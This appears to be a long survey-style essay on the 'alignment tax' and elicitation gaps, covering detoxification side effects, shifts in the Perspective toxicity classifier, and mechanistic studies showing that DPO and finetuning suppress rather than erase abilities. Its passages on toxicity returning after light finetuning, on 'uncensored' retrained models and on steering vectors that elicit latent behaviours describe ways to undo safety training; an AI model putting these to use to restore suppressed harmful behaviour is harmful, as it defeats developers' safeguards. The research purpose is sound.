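If a filter throws out 99 of every 100 texts about women actors, the per-token loss on a 100-token text about them rises by at most 0.046. Perplexity therefore rises by less than 5%, even though the topic has almost vanished from the output. Welbl and colleagues, who state this bound, conclude that a large gap in loss can demonstrate bias but a small gap doesn't rule it out.

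These experiments show that optimising against a toxicity classifier can weaken a useful ability, but most of them provide little evidence about what finetuning does. A model retrained on filtered text never learned what the filter removed, so it has no hidden ability that could be elicited. PPLM, GeDi and output filtering leave the original weights unchanged, so switching them off restores the original model. Only Xu and colleagues' finetuning changed the weights of a model that already had the ability.

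### Eighty written answers

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, reported a far smaller side effect. The two OpenAI researchers first wrote down how a model should behave on eight sensitive subjects. They then had a professional writer answer 80 questions in line with those descriptions, in 40 to 340 words each, and finetuned GPT-3 on the answers. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects such as history and technology, and the other ten targeted GPT-3's weaknesses, with questions like "What makes a person beautiful?"

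Perspective toxicity scores fell, most sharply for the largest model, and human evaluators found that the new outputs matched the intended positions better. A control model finetuned on 100 snippets of books and Wikipedia scored between the original model and the one finetuned on the intended positions, so good prose alone accounted for some of the improvement.

To check whether finetuning had damaged the model's capabilities, Solaiman and Dennison ran 18 tests on the 175-billion-parameter model before and after. Six scores rose, eleven fell and one stayed the same. The biggest change was in six-digit addition, where the score fell from 78.6% to 76.6%.

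Several differences in design could explain why this team found so little damage. A writer produced the training text and Perspective only checked the result, so the classifier's mistakes about dialect couldn't enter training through the reward. Two passes over 80 answers also change a model much less than retraining it on a fifth of its data, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than DeepMind's model. Results on LAMBADA, the only test both teams ran, suggest that the difference in damage is partly real. GPT-3's score fell only from 84.3% to 83.5%, although the models and test conditions differed too much for an exact comparison.

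But the tests also differed in what they could detect. Thirteen of Solaiman and Dennison's 18 tests were arithmetic, including adding up the digits of a number, and the rest covered tasks such as trivia, anagrams and picking the most likely ending to a story. None measured how well the model handled African-American English or text about minorities. Xu and colleagues didn't test arithmetic, so the same model could easily pass Solaiman and Dennison's tests and fail theirs.

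Under one of the eight written positions, the model should not diagnose medical conditions or recommend treatment. There were legal and safety reasons for this in 2021, but a model that followed it would show the traveller with the swollen calf less of its medical knowledge than before, and a test of six-digit addition would not detect the change.

### A broader target and its tax

OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues trained it to match contractors' preferences among whole answers and used the toxicity score only to evaluate the result. The 175-billion-parameter models had these average Perspective scores on RealToxicityPrompts:

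| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful text, and it was considerably more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text. Asking GPT-3 to be respectful barely changed its toxicity. *UniDetox* (2025) found a similarly weak effect in other models. A safety instruction in the prompt detoxified OPT-6.7B a little, failed on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and made the text much less varied. RLHF therefore seems to have made InstructGPT better at following instructions about tone without removing its ability to write toxic text.

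Ranking the models by toxicity alone would also have put the wrong one first. In the human evaluation, the model finetuned only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but its continuations fitted the prompt worst and contractors liked it least.

InstructGPT's alignment tax shows up in tests of reading and translation. SQuADv2 contains questions about passages, some of which can't be answered from the passage, and DROP contains questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage. In each pair of rows below, the first row is for a plain prompt and the second is for a prompt with solved examples. Higher scores are better.

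| Test and prompt | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, plain | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, plain | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, plain | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

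The two kinds of prompt make it possible to separate losses that a better prompt repairs from losses that it doesn't. Write *S*₀ and *S*₁ for the plain-prompt scores before and after tuning, *C*₀ and *C*₁ for the best scores with the permitted methods, and *G* = *C* − *S* for the elicitation gap. Then

$$\underbrace{S_0-S_1}_{\text{tax}}=\underbrace{(C_0-C_1)}_{\text{fall in the maximum}}+\underbrace{(G_1-G_0)}_{\text{widening of the gap}}$$

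The first term on the right is damage, at least as far as we can measure with the permitted methods, and the second is suppression. On DROP, training on demonstrations lowered GPT-3's score with the plain prompt by 11.7 points. If the few-shot prompt counts as the best permitted method, the maximum rose by 0.6 points, so the whole drop was suppression. The model could still do the task but needed examples of the kind of answer the test required.

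RLHF, by contrast, lowered the DROP score by 14.5 points, and the few-shot prompt recovered only about half of that. It recovered even less on SQuADv2 and translation. Few-shot prompting alone can't show whether the missing points were permanently lost.

With ordinary pretraining text mixed into the RLHF updates, the team maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(a)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\ln\pi(x)\right]$$

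where π is the model in training, π_SFT is the demonstration-trained model it started from, and γ sets the weight on pretraining text. The first part is the usual reward minus a penalty for straying. The second rewards the model for still predicting web pages and books well. It brought SQuADv2 with examples back to GPT-3's level, while contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

The team also tried a heavier penalty for straying from the starting model, but raising β to 100 times its default on the smallest model didn't fully restore the lost scores, and it lowered the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the prompts used in RLHF. It can keep those answers close to the starting model's while the weights change in ways that worsen other abilities, such as translation from French. Training on pretraining text covers far more of what the starting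 model could do.

### What the preferences brought out

Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred InstructGPT to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time, but this result depends on how well GPT-3 was prompted. To choose the prompt, two members of the team each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted their best two prefixes, and the team kept the one with the highest reward-model score. Both members knew the model well and put in more effort than most users would. The result therefore shows that preference training brought out something that two hours of searching for prompts had missed, though a longer search might have found more of it.

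A second comparison isolates the effect of the finetuning target. The team also finetuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. These collections favour tasks that a computer can score, like classification and short-answer questions. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, although InstructGPT had learned from far fewer examples.

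Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. First, classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the model for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up roughly 57%, so a million examples of easily scored tasks left out much of what customers wanted. Second, the tasks in the public collections aren't varied enough. Contractors' preferences cover tone, relevance, completeness and whether the model did what the user asked, so training on them rewards improvement in all of these.

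Some of the improvement was on tasks where the contractors had given almost no feedback. More than 96% of the training data was English, and very little of it concerned code. Yet InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3, which answered one question about code in about half its attempts. So little data on code could hardly have taught the model to read programs, so GPT-3 must have had most of that skill already, and the training made it respond to the question more often. This is better evidence of elicitation than the preference figures, since contractors may prefer an answer for its style, but it comes from a few examples that the team picked by hand.

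### A score that moves

All the toxicity results so far, except the human ratings, depend on automatic classifiers, mostly Perspective. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective becomes less reliable as detoxification succeeds. When a model had been strongly detoxified, human annotators judged most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the flagged outputs from their most strictly filtered model. Lowering the score further at that point may mainly remove harmless text about gay people.

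Human ratings also differed from Perspective's scores across dialects. After strict filtering, 22% of prompts in African-American English still led to at least one output that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 14% of prompts in White-Aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both.

The classifier also changes over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of openings that counted as toxic had dropped from 21,744 under the original scores, which dated from before September 2020, to 11,676. The collection originally had 25,000 full sentences in each quarter of the toxicity scale. Under the new scores, the top quarter had about 5,000 and the bottom quarter almost 49,000.

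Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark run at Stanford that was less than a year old. Only 13 models got a new value for the share of toxic outputs, but this changed 24 places in the ranking, because a new score for one model can also change the ranks of others. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

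Changes to Perspective can make a new method look better than older ones when it isn't. One detoxification method, UDDIA, had a published toxicity score of 33.2%, and a few months later the same outputs scored 23.6%. A team that scored its new method with the current Perspective and took the scores for other methods from older papers could report a large improvement that came from the change in the scorer. The paper that reported UDDIA's lower score recommends rescoring all methods' outputs at the same time. After Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to rescore outputs with the tool that produced most of the published figures.

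The 2021 findings about detoxified models still hold, because each team scored its models before and after detoxification within one study, and the losses on dialect didn't depend on Perspective's version. But toxicity scores from 2020 and 2023 can't be compared directly. A developer who trains a model to lower its score is also training it to avoid whatever that year's version of the classifier rates as toxic.

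### Toxicity that comes back

If finetuning for politeness had erased a model's ability to write abuse, further finetuning on harmless text should not restore it. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested this in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, using six small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They trained each developer-tuned version once through Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. A hate-speech classifier then scored the models' continuations of 2,400 prompts, nearly half of which the researchers had chosen because they were severely toxic.

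| Model | Base | Developer-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became clearly more toxic after finetuning on Dolly, and Gemma-2B became more toxic than its base model. Dolly is very unlikely to have taught them to be abusive, so the ability must have survived the developers' tuning. Finetuning on Dolly may simply have made the models more likely to continue any text they were given, including abusive text.

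The effect of retraining is hard to predict from its purpose. Hawkins and colleagues also tested retrained models that other people had published. A version of Llama-2 meant to be uncensored produced toxic text 10% of the time, while a version of Gemma-2 retrained for a similar purpose stayed at 0.8%.

This indirectly supports the argument about unused abilities. It shows that a model can score low on toxicity while keeping an ability to produce toxic text that light finetuning quickly restores, so a narrow score is little guide to what the model can still do. But developers wanted to remove that ability, and the researchers didn't test whether anything useful was suppressed or restored along with it.

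### Keeping the toxic text

Developers could avoid some of this by removing abusive text from the training data, but that text also teaches the model to recognise abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing the most toxic 9% of one training collection lowered a combined score for producing toxic text by about 18% and a score for identifying it by about 1%. The trade-off was much worse with DeepMind's stricter filter.

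In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of filtering it out. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, that ranged from 0 to 25%. Holding the clean text constant removes a weakness of the filtering experiments, in which removing abuse also reduces the amount of other text in the training data.

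As the share of 4chan in their training data grew, the base models became more toxic but also better at detecting toxicity. A moderate amount of 4chan also slightly raised their scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. When the researchers steered the models away from toxic text during generation, the models trained on 4chan ended up less toxic than the one trained without it, as long as the share was not too high. Steering also preserved more of their general ability than the other detoxification methods tested, including supervised finetuning. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of abuse represents it more separately from everything else, so steering against it disturbs the rest less.

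If this holds for larger models, how much a model loses when its toxicity is reduced depends partly on what it learned beforehand, and the losses of 2021 were avoidable. The experiment used very small models by current standards, and the authors don't recommend a 25% share.

### From toxicity to the safety tax

By 2025 most developers worried less about insults than about models helping people do harm, and researchers had turned to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Teaching a model to reason often undoes some of its earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) repaired this with another round of safety training and then measured the effect on reasoning. One set of training examples, SafeChain, consists of safe answers written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The other, DirectRefusal, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

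Training on either DirectRefusal or SafeChain made the models safer but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. DirectRefusal improved safety more and lowered accuracy more. This may be because refusals look nothing like the text the model had learned to write, so learning them changes the model more. If so, examples closer to its own style would do less harm. The researchers considered this explanation but found that SafeChain, which came from a model related to DeepSeek's, improved the safety of a DeepSeek model less than that of the other models. If the DeepSeek model kept more of its reasoning ability, that may be because the training changed it less.

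Later work has reduced the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better balance between safety and reasoning, and that another method freezes, during safety training, the weights that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews a study of RLHF by Lin and colleagues, who tested several remedies and found that the best was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model. According to the survey, a slight loss remained even with merging.

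These results suggest that safety training can affect the rest of a model, but that developers can keep the side effects small if they measure them and work to limit them.

### What an unchanged benchmark can hide

Many developers now routinely measure side effects. In Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated alignment researchers, for example, AI systems that carry out alignment research tried to reduce one failure at a time. The project rejected methods that significantly lowered scores on MMLU, GSM8K (school-level maths problems) or IFEval (which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit). This is a sensible guard against losses like InstructGPT's on DROP.

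The smallest loss the guard can detect depends on the number of test questions. GSM8K has 1,319, so if two models each get about 80% of them right, their scores must differ by roughly 3 points to be significantly different under a standard test that treats the two sets of answers as independent. The guard doesn't measure losses outside the three benchmarks, such as worse prediction of African-American English.

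A more basic limit, which larger tests would not remove, is that the starting model's score serves as the standard even if the model could have scored much higher. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training. By this definition, the tax is zero if performance stays level or rises.

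In the equation for DROP, the tax depends on the change in the gap, *G*₁ − *G*₀, not on the gap's initial size. If toxicity training leaves the symptom model's plain score at 41 and its best score at 72, the tax is zero. It would also be zero if the model had never been able to score above 41. A developer who runs only the plain prompt would see lower toxicity and an unchanged benchmark score in both cases.

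The plain score can even stay at 41 while the maximum falls from 72 to 60. The training would then have damaged an ability that nobody was using, and the benchmark would again show nothing. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to look for better prompts or try light finetuning both before and after the toxicity training, with the same effort each time. Ouyang and colleagues took a small step toward this by measuring few-shot scores, which showed no loss on DROP where there had appeared to be a loss of 11.7 points.

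## Measurements of what remains inside a tuned model

Besides trying more prompts, researchers can look inside a tuned model's network to find out whether it still has an ability. Yudkowsky wanted to do this with GPT-3's medical knowledge, and several teams have since tried it on models small enough to study closely. Two of those teams looked at training against toxicity.

### Activations, probes and steering

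A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adds its output to those numbers. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular text, both in the residual stream and inside the layers. They change with the text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

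Much of each layer consists of neurons. If **x** is the stream that reaches them, together they add

$$\sum_i m_i\mathbf{v}_i,\qquad m_i=\varphi(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

where **k** and **v** are weights. Neuron *i* compares the stream with its pattern **k**ᵢ, and the function φ turns the result into an activation *m*ᵢ, which is large for a good match and close to zero for a poor one. The neuron then adds **v**ᵢ to the stream, multiplied by *m*ᵢ. After the last layer, the network scores every token *w* by comparing the stream with that token's own vector **e**_w. Adding *m***v** therefore multiplies the token's relative probability by exp(*m* **e**_w·**v**), and a researcher can see which words a neuron promotes by sorting the vocabulary by **e**_w·**v**.

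Most activations have no such obvious meaning, so researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input. For the symptom model, they could record the activations **h** for 2,000 answers that physicians have marked right or wrong, and fit

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\mathbf{h})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only **w** and *b* change in this training. If the probe does well on new questions, the activations contain information about which answers are correct. This doesn't prove that the network uses the information when it writes. A probe that fails doesn't prove that the information is missing either, because it may be in another layer or in a form too complicated for a small classifier.

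Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its output. Researchers add a vector to the activations while the model writes, replacing **h** with **h** + α**v**. If adding a "medical" direction makes the advice better, the direction affects behaviour, which no probe can establish. But the model may never move in that direction by itself, and a large enough α turns any text into gibberish. In a related test, activation patching, researchers copy activations from one model into another to measure how much of the difference between the models those activations explain.

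### How preference training made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used a probe and steering to study how training against toxicity changes GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per token. They first trained the probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Its input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

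The probe's weights **w** form a direction in the stream, so the team picked the 128 neurons whose **v** pointed closest to that direction. The top ones promoted mostly swear words and insults. To check that these directions affect what GPT-2 writes, the team subtracted one at a time from the stream while the model continued 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they lead to extremely toxic text.

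They then trained GPT-2 with direct preference optimization, or DPO, a simpler alternative to RLHF that needs no reward model. It relies on the formula for the best distribution under a penalty for straying, which one can rearrange to give the difference in reward between two answers:

$$R(a)-R(b)=\beta\ln\frac{q^*(a)}{p_0(a)}-\beta\ln\frac{q^*(b)}{p_0(b)}$$

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to the answers. DPO takes pairs of texts, one preferred and one not, and adjusts the tuned model until the right-hand side is large and positive for most pairs. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred text was GPT-2's most likely continuation, and the other was one that PPLM had steered towards toxicity with the team's probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

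| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Subtract one toxic neuron's vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

This is close to training on a fixed metric. The two texts in each pair differed mainly in what the probe measures. The better one was what GPT-2 would have written anyway, so nothing in the data rewarded writing better than GPT-2 already did.

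Training cut toxicity by more than half but hardly changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues compared each set of weights before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and every value was above 0.99. The toxic neurons kept the same vectors but fired less.

The toxic neurons fired less because the stream that reached them had moved. Suppose a toxic neuron fires when **k**·**x** is above zero, and an abusive prompt gave 0.4 before training. If training makes earlier layers add an offset **δ** with **k**·**δ** = −0.6, the same prompt now gives −0.2 and the neuron barely fires, even though its own weights have not changed. The offset came from tiny changes to many earlier neurons. If 50,000 neurons each move the stream by 0.0001 in the same direction, they move it by 5 in total, whereas the same number of random moves would mostly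 cancel and typically leave about 0.02.

Lee and colleagues conclude that training bypassed the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. They also reversed the change, which returned toxicity to 0.458. This agrees with Hawkins and colleagues' finding that toxicity comes back after harmless finetuning. Less is known about whether GPT-2 kept its other abilities. Perplexity rose by about 8%, and the overlap between GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real text stayed the same, but these are broad checks of language quality and could miss the loss of a particular skill.

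### Which neurons account for the drop

Subtracting a toxic direction lowers toxicity, but that doesn't mean DPO lowers it the same way. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using activation patching on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe's direction to the average values those neurons had after DPO. If DPO works mainly by quieting these neurons, patching them should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity.

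Patching only the toxic neurons reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The team then patched every neuron whose contribution to the toxic direction had fallen during DPO. The toxicity scores come from a classifier called Detoxify, so they aren't comparable with Lee and colleagues' Perspective scores.

| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | All reducing neurons patched | After DPO |
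|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Yang and colleagues sort the reducing neurons into four groups by whether their vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. After training, neurons that point towards toxicity were less active and those that point away from it were more active. Negative activations matter because the φ in these models gives a small negative number, not zero, when a neuron is inactive, so even inactive neurons contribute slightly.

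The four groups cover practically everything that lowered toxicity because any neuron must point towards or away from toxicity and have a positive or negative activation. In GPT-2 medium they contain about 57,500 of the model's 98,304 neurons. The near-even split in DPO's changes is more informative. In each model, 52% to 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it. Patching only the helpful changes leaves out the opposing ones, which is probably why it beat DPO in two of the models.

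The papers agree that the toxic ability remains after tuning, but disagree about how tuning suppresses it. Lee and colleagues already described an offset spread over many neurons, but thought it worked by keeping a few toxic neurons from activating. Yang and colleagues argue that most of the effect bypasses those neurons and is the sum of many small contributions. They think the ability remains because tuning penalizes straying from the original model, and a small change across the whole network incurs a smaller penalty than a large change in one place. If so, the same penalty that protects the model's other abilities also preserves the toxic one.

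Yang and colleagues also tried to imitate DPO without training, by changing the activations of the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe by 1% each. In Llama-3.1-8B this lowered toxicity to 0.241, the same level DPO reached. But it also lowered the overlap score on Wikipedia sentences from 0.225 to 0.196, whereas DPO lowered it only to 0.221.

### Finetuning as a thin wrapper

Toxicity is awkward to study because nobody knows exactly what GPT-2 learned about it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used simpler tasks that they could define completely. They trained small transformers to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In one version, almost all the counting examples asked for the letter *a*, and only one in a thousand asked for *b*. They then finetuned the model to count *b*.

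In the finetuning strings, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model can use the shortcut of counting *a* and adding one to get every example right. If *f* is the old ability and *g* is "add one", finetuning only needs to produce *g*(*f*(string)). Jain and colleagues call *g* a wrapper.

After finetuning, the models that had seen little of *b* did well only on strings with the shortcut, and their accuracy at counting *a* had collapsed. A probe could still read the number of *a*s from their activations, though an ordinary test would have suggested that they had lost the old skill and learned a new one. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons made the model count *a* correctly again and perform worse at the task it had just learned. Another experiment used a transformer with a counting program written directly into its weights with a tool called Tracr. After finetuning at a low learning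 rate (small changes to the weights at each step), this model still attended to the letter *a*.

These results depend heavily on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues finetuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. The wrapper was clearest at the lower rate, while the higher rate sometimes made the old count harder for the probe to find. They chose these rates because developers commonly finetune at low ones, but the finding that finetuning rarely changes abilities is therefore partly a result of using low learning rates.

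After finetuning, models that had often seen both letters in pretraining relearned to count *a* in 100 to 1,000 updates. Models that had rarely seen *b* needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* first, and so had no earlier skill at counting *a*, needed about 4,500 updates and a higher learning rate. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 is evidence that some of the ability remained, but finetuning had hidden it so well that recovering it took about two-thirds as many updates as learning it for the first time.

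A more realistic experiment used models that write short children's stories. The researchers finetuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on twists again. With one finetuning method, a classifier found twists in 12% of stories, the same share as for a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 updates of retraining, the share was 56% for the finetuned model and 31% for the control. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories, so the difference between 56% and 31% could be due to chance. The loss during retraining is more convincing evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 updates in the finetuned models and never got as low in the comparison models.

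These results fit the argument about fixed metrics well. Training made the smallest change that achieved a good score and left the model's other computations in place. The results also give a reason to distrust finetuning as a test of what a model can do, because a model with a wrapper can score well on the finetuning task without having learned it.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but doesn't state

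The researchers had already seen the original model count letters and write insults, but the argument about health advice depends on a model having knowledge that never appears in its ordinary answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They asked roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represents a musician.

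They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Take all pairs (*a*, *ã*) of a right and a plausible wrong answer to a question *q*, call this set Ω, and let *S* be any score computed from the model. Then

$$K(q;S)=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

is the share of pairs that *S* puts in the right order. A score is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external score.

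One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, which makes the question harder. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's probability of writing each answer was higher for the right answer in only three pairs, and was by far the highest for "BMW". Its probability of saying yes when asked whether each answer was correct ranked five pairs correctly. A probe on its activations ranked all eight correctly.

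The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. These are relative gaps, so a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. Asking the model to judge answers always gave the best external score, so some of what the models failed to state could still be elicited by showing them the answer and asking whether it was correct.

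To find out how deeply a fact can be hidden, the researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list, and in 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 95% of such batches, so sampling is effectively unable to find these facts.

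This matters for the raters who can't tell good medical advice from bad. In principle, developers could train a probe on questions with known answers and use it to choose among a model's answers to new ones. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the 1,000 samples:

| Method of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's ordinary answer | 21.2% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 22.3% |
| Sampled answer that the probe ranks highest | 23.7% |
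| Same, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |

The probe raised accuracy by 2.5 points but needed a thousand samples per question. Accuracy could rise another 8.3 points if the model ever wrote the right answers.

The size of the gap depends on how much effort the researchers put into the internal and external scores, just as the elicitation gap depends on which methods are permitted. The definition compares the internal score with every possible external score, but the researchers tested only three and didn't optimise the wording of their prompts. Better prompts could shrink the gap, and a better probe could widen it. The researchers also trained the probe on 2,000 questions with labelled answers but did no such training for the external scores. A fairer comparison would finetune the same model on those questions to judge answers. Because all three models were already instruction-tuned,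 the experiment can't show whether tuning hid these facts or the base models also failed to state them.

### What a probe may learn for itself

The main objection to these measurements is that a probe may learn the task from its labels instead of revealing what the network has computed. With 1,024 activations per text, a linear probe can match almost any labels, even random ones, on up to about a thousand texts. Good accuracy on new texts rules out pure memorising, but the probe may still have learned something general that the network never computed. For example, a probe trained on physicians' labels could learn some medicine from them.

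Lee and colleagues' toxicity probe is open to this objection. It was trained on half a million labelled comments, and GPT-2's activations retain much of the information about which words a comment contains, so the probe could have learned from the labels which words are rude. Its 94% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about GPT-2. Their later findings support their conclusion better, because the labels can't explain why neurons in the original network promote swear words or why subtracting those neurons' vectors makes the network's text less toxic.

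In the story experiment, Jain and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on a control model that had never seen plot twists in pretraining. Its accuracy there had to come from the probe itself and general features of the text, so only accuracy above that level was evidence of what pretraining on twists had taught. At the lower learning rate, none of the finetuning methods removed much of this extra accuracy. The pattern was similar but weaker at the higher rate.

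Gekhman and colleagues used questions such as who wrote a particular novel, where knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. They also removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the probe could hardly have learned the test answers from its training labels. Training on 1,000 questions worked almost as well as training on 2,000, which also suggests that the probe wasn't accumulating facts.

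The probe could still have learned a general clue. For example, a model's activations may show that it is unsure, and unsure answers are more often wrong. The team therefore ranked answers to the same question, where knowing that the question is hard doesn't help. To make the probe distinguish between answers rather than between questions, they also trained it mostly on questions that the model could answer, pairing the model's ordinary answer with a randomly sampled wrong one. They didn't test whether other training data would have done worse. A probe trained this way might prefer answers that the model finds likely, but that preference would lower the rank of an answer that the model never writes.

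The probe may still be ranking the right answer first partly because it names a real person or company, while some of the sampled answers are invented. One could test this by adding the right answer from a different question of the same type to the candidates and counting how often the probe ranks it first. If that happened in close to 7% of questions, this effect would account for most of the apparent deeply hidden knowledge.

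### Steering without showing the right answers

Steering can avoid the problem if nobody uses correct answers to choose the vector. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) add a vector of fixed length at an early layer and train it, without labels or a target behaviour, to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. If a small change has a large effect, it is probably along a direction that the network uses. Adding random vectors of the same length mostly just changed the wording of the model's usual answer.

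They tried this on Qwen-1.8B, a base model with 1.8 billion weights, using a single arithmetic prompt. The prompt contained one solved problem, "a=6+2, b=3+7. What is a*b?", with the answer 80 and no working, followed by the same question for a=5+6 and b=2+7. Of 32 vectors, 7 made the model write out its working. With one of these, the model first repeated the 80 from the example, then worked out both sums, multiplied 11 by 9 and got 99.

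On other problems of the same form, this vector raised accuracy from 11% to 63%. Its training used one prompt and no right answers, so it couldn't have taught the model to multiply. The gain is therefore better evidence of elicitation than many finetuning results. It is not evidence of damage from tuning, because Qwen-1.8B was a base model.

But this result comes from one vector on one narrow task in a very small model. The scoring was also lenient, since a text passed if the correct result appeared in one of a few set phrases, even after a wrong first guess. The 11% was low by design, because the solved example encouraged the model to answer at once, and small models multiply poorly that way. Mack and Turner chose the task because people already knew that prompts can make models work step by step, but they give no score for such a prompt, which might also have reached 63%.

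## Experiments in which the full ability is known

Mack and Turner didn't know how well Qwen-1.8B could do at best, so their result doesn't show how much of its ability was still unused. Most attempts to measure an elicitation gap have this problem. Several teams have avoided it by choosing a task on which they already know the full performance, withholding whatever produces it (a password, correct answers or expert help), and measuring how much of that performance a method can recover.

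### The share of a gap that a method recovers

Burns and colleagues report such results as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{achieved}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

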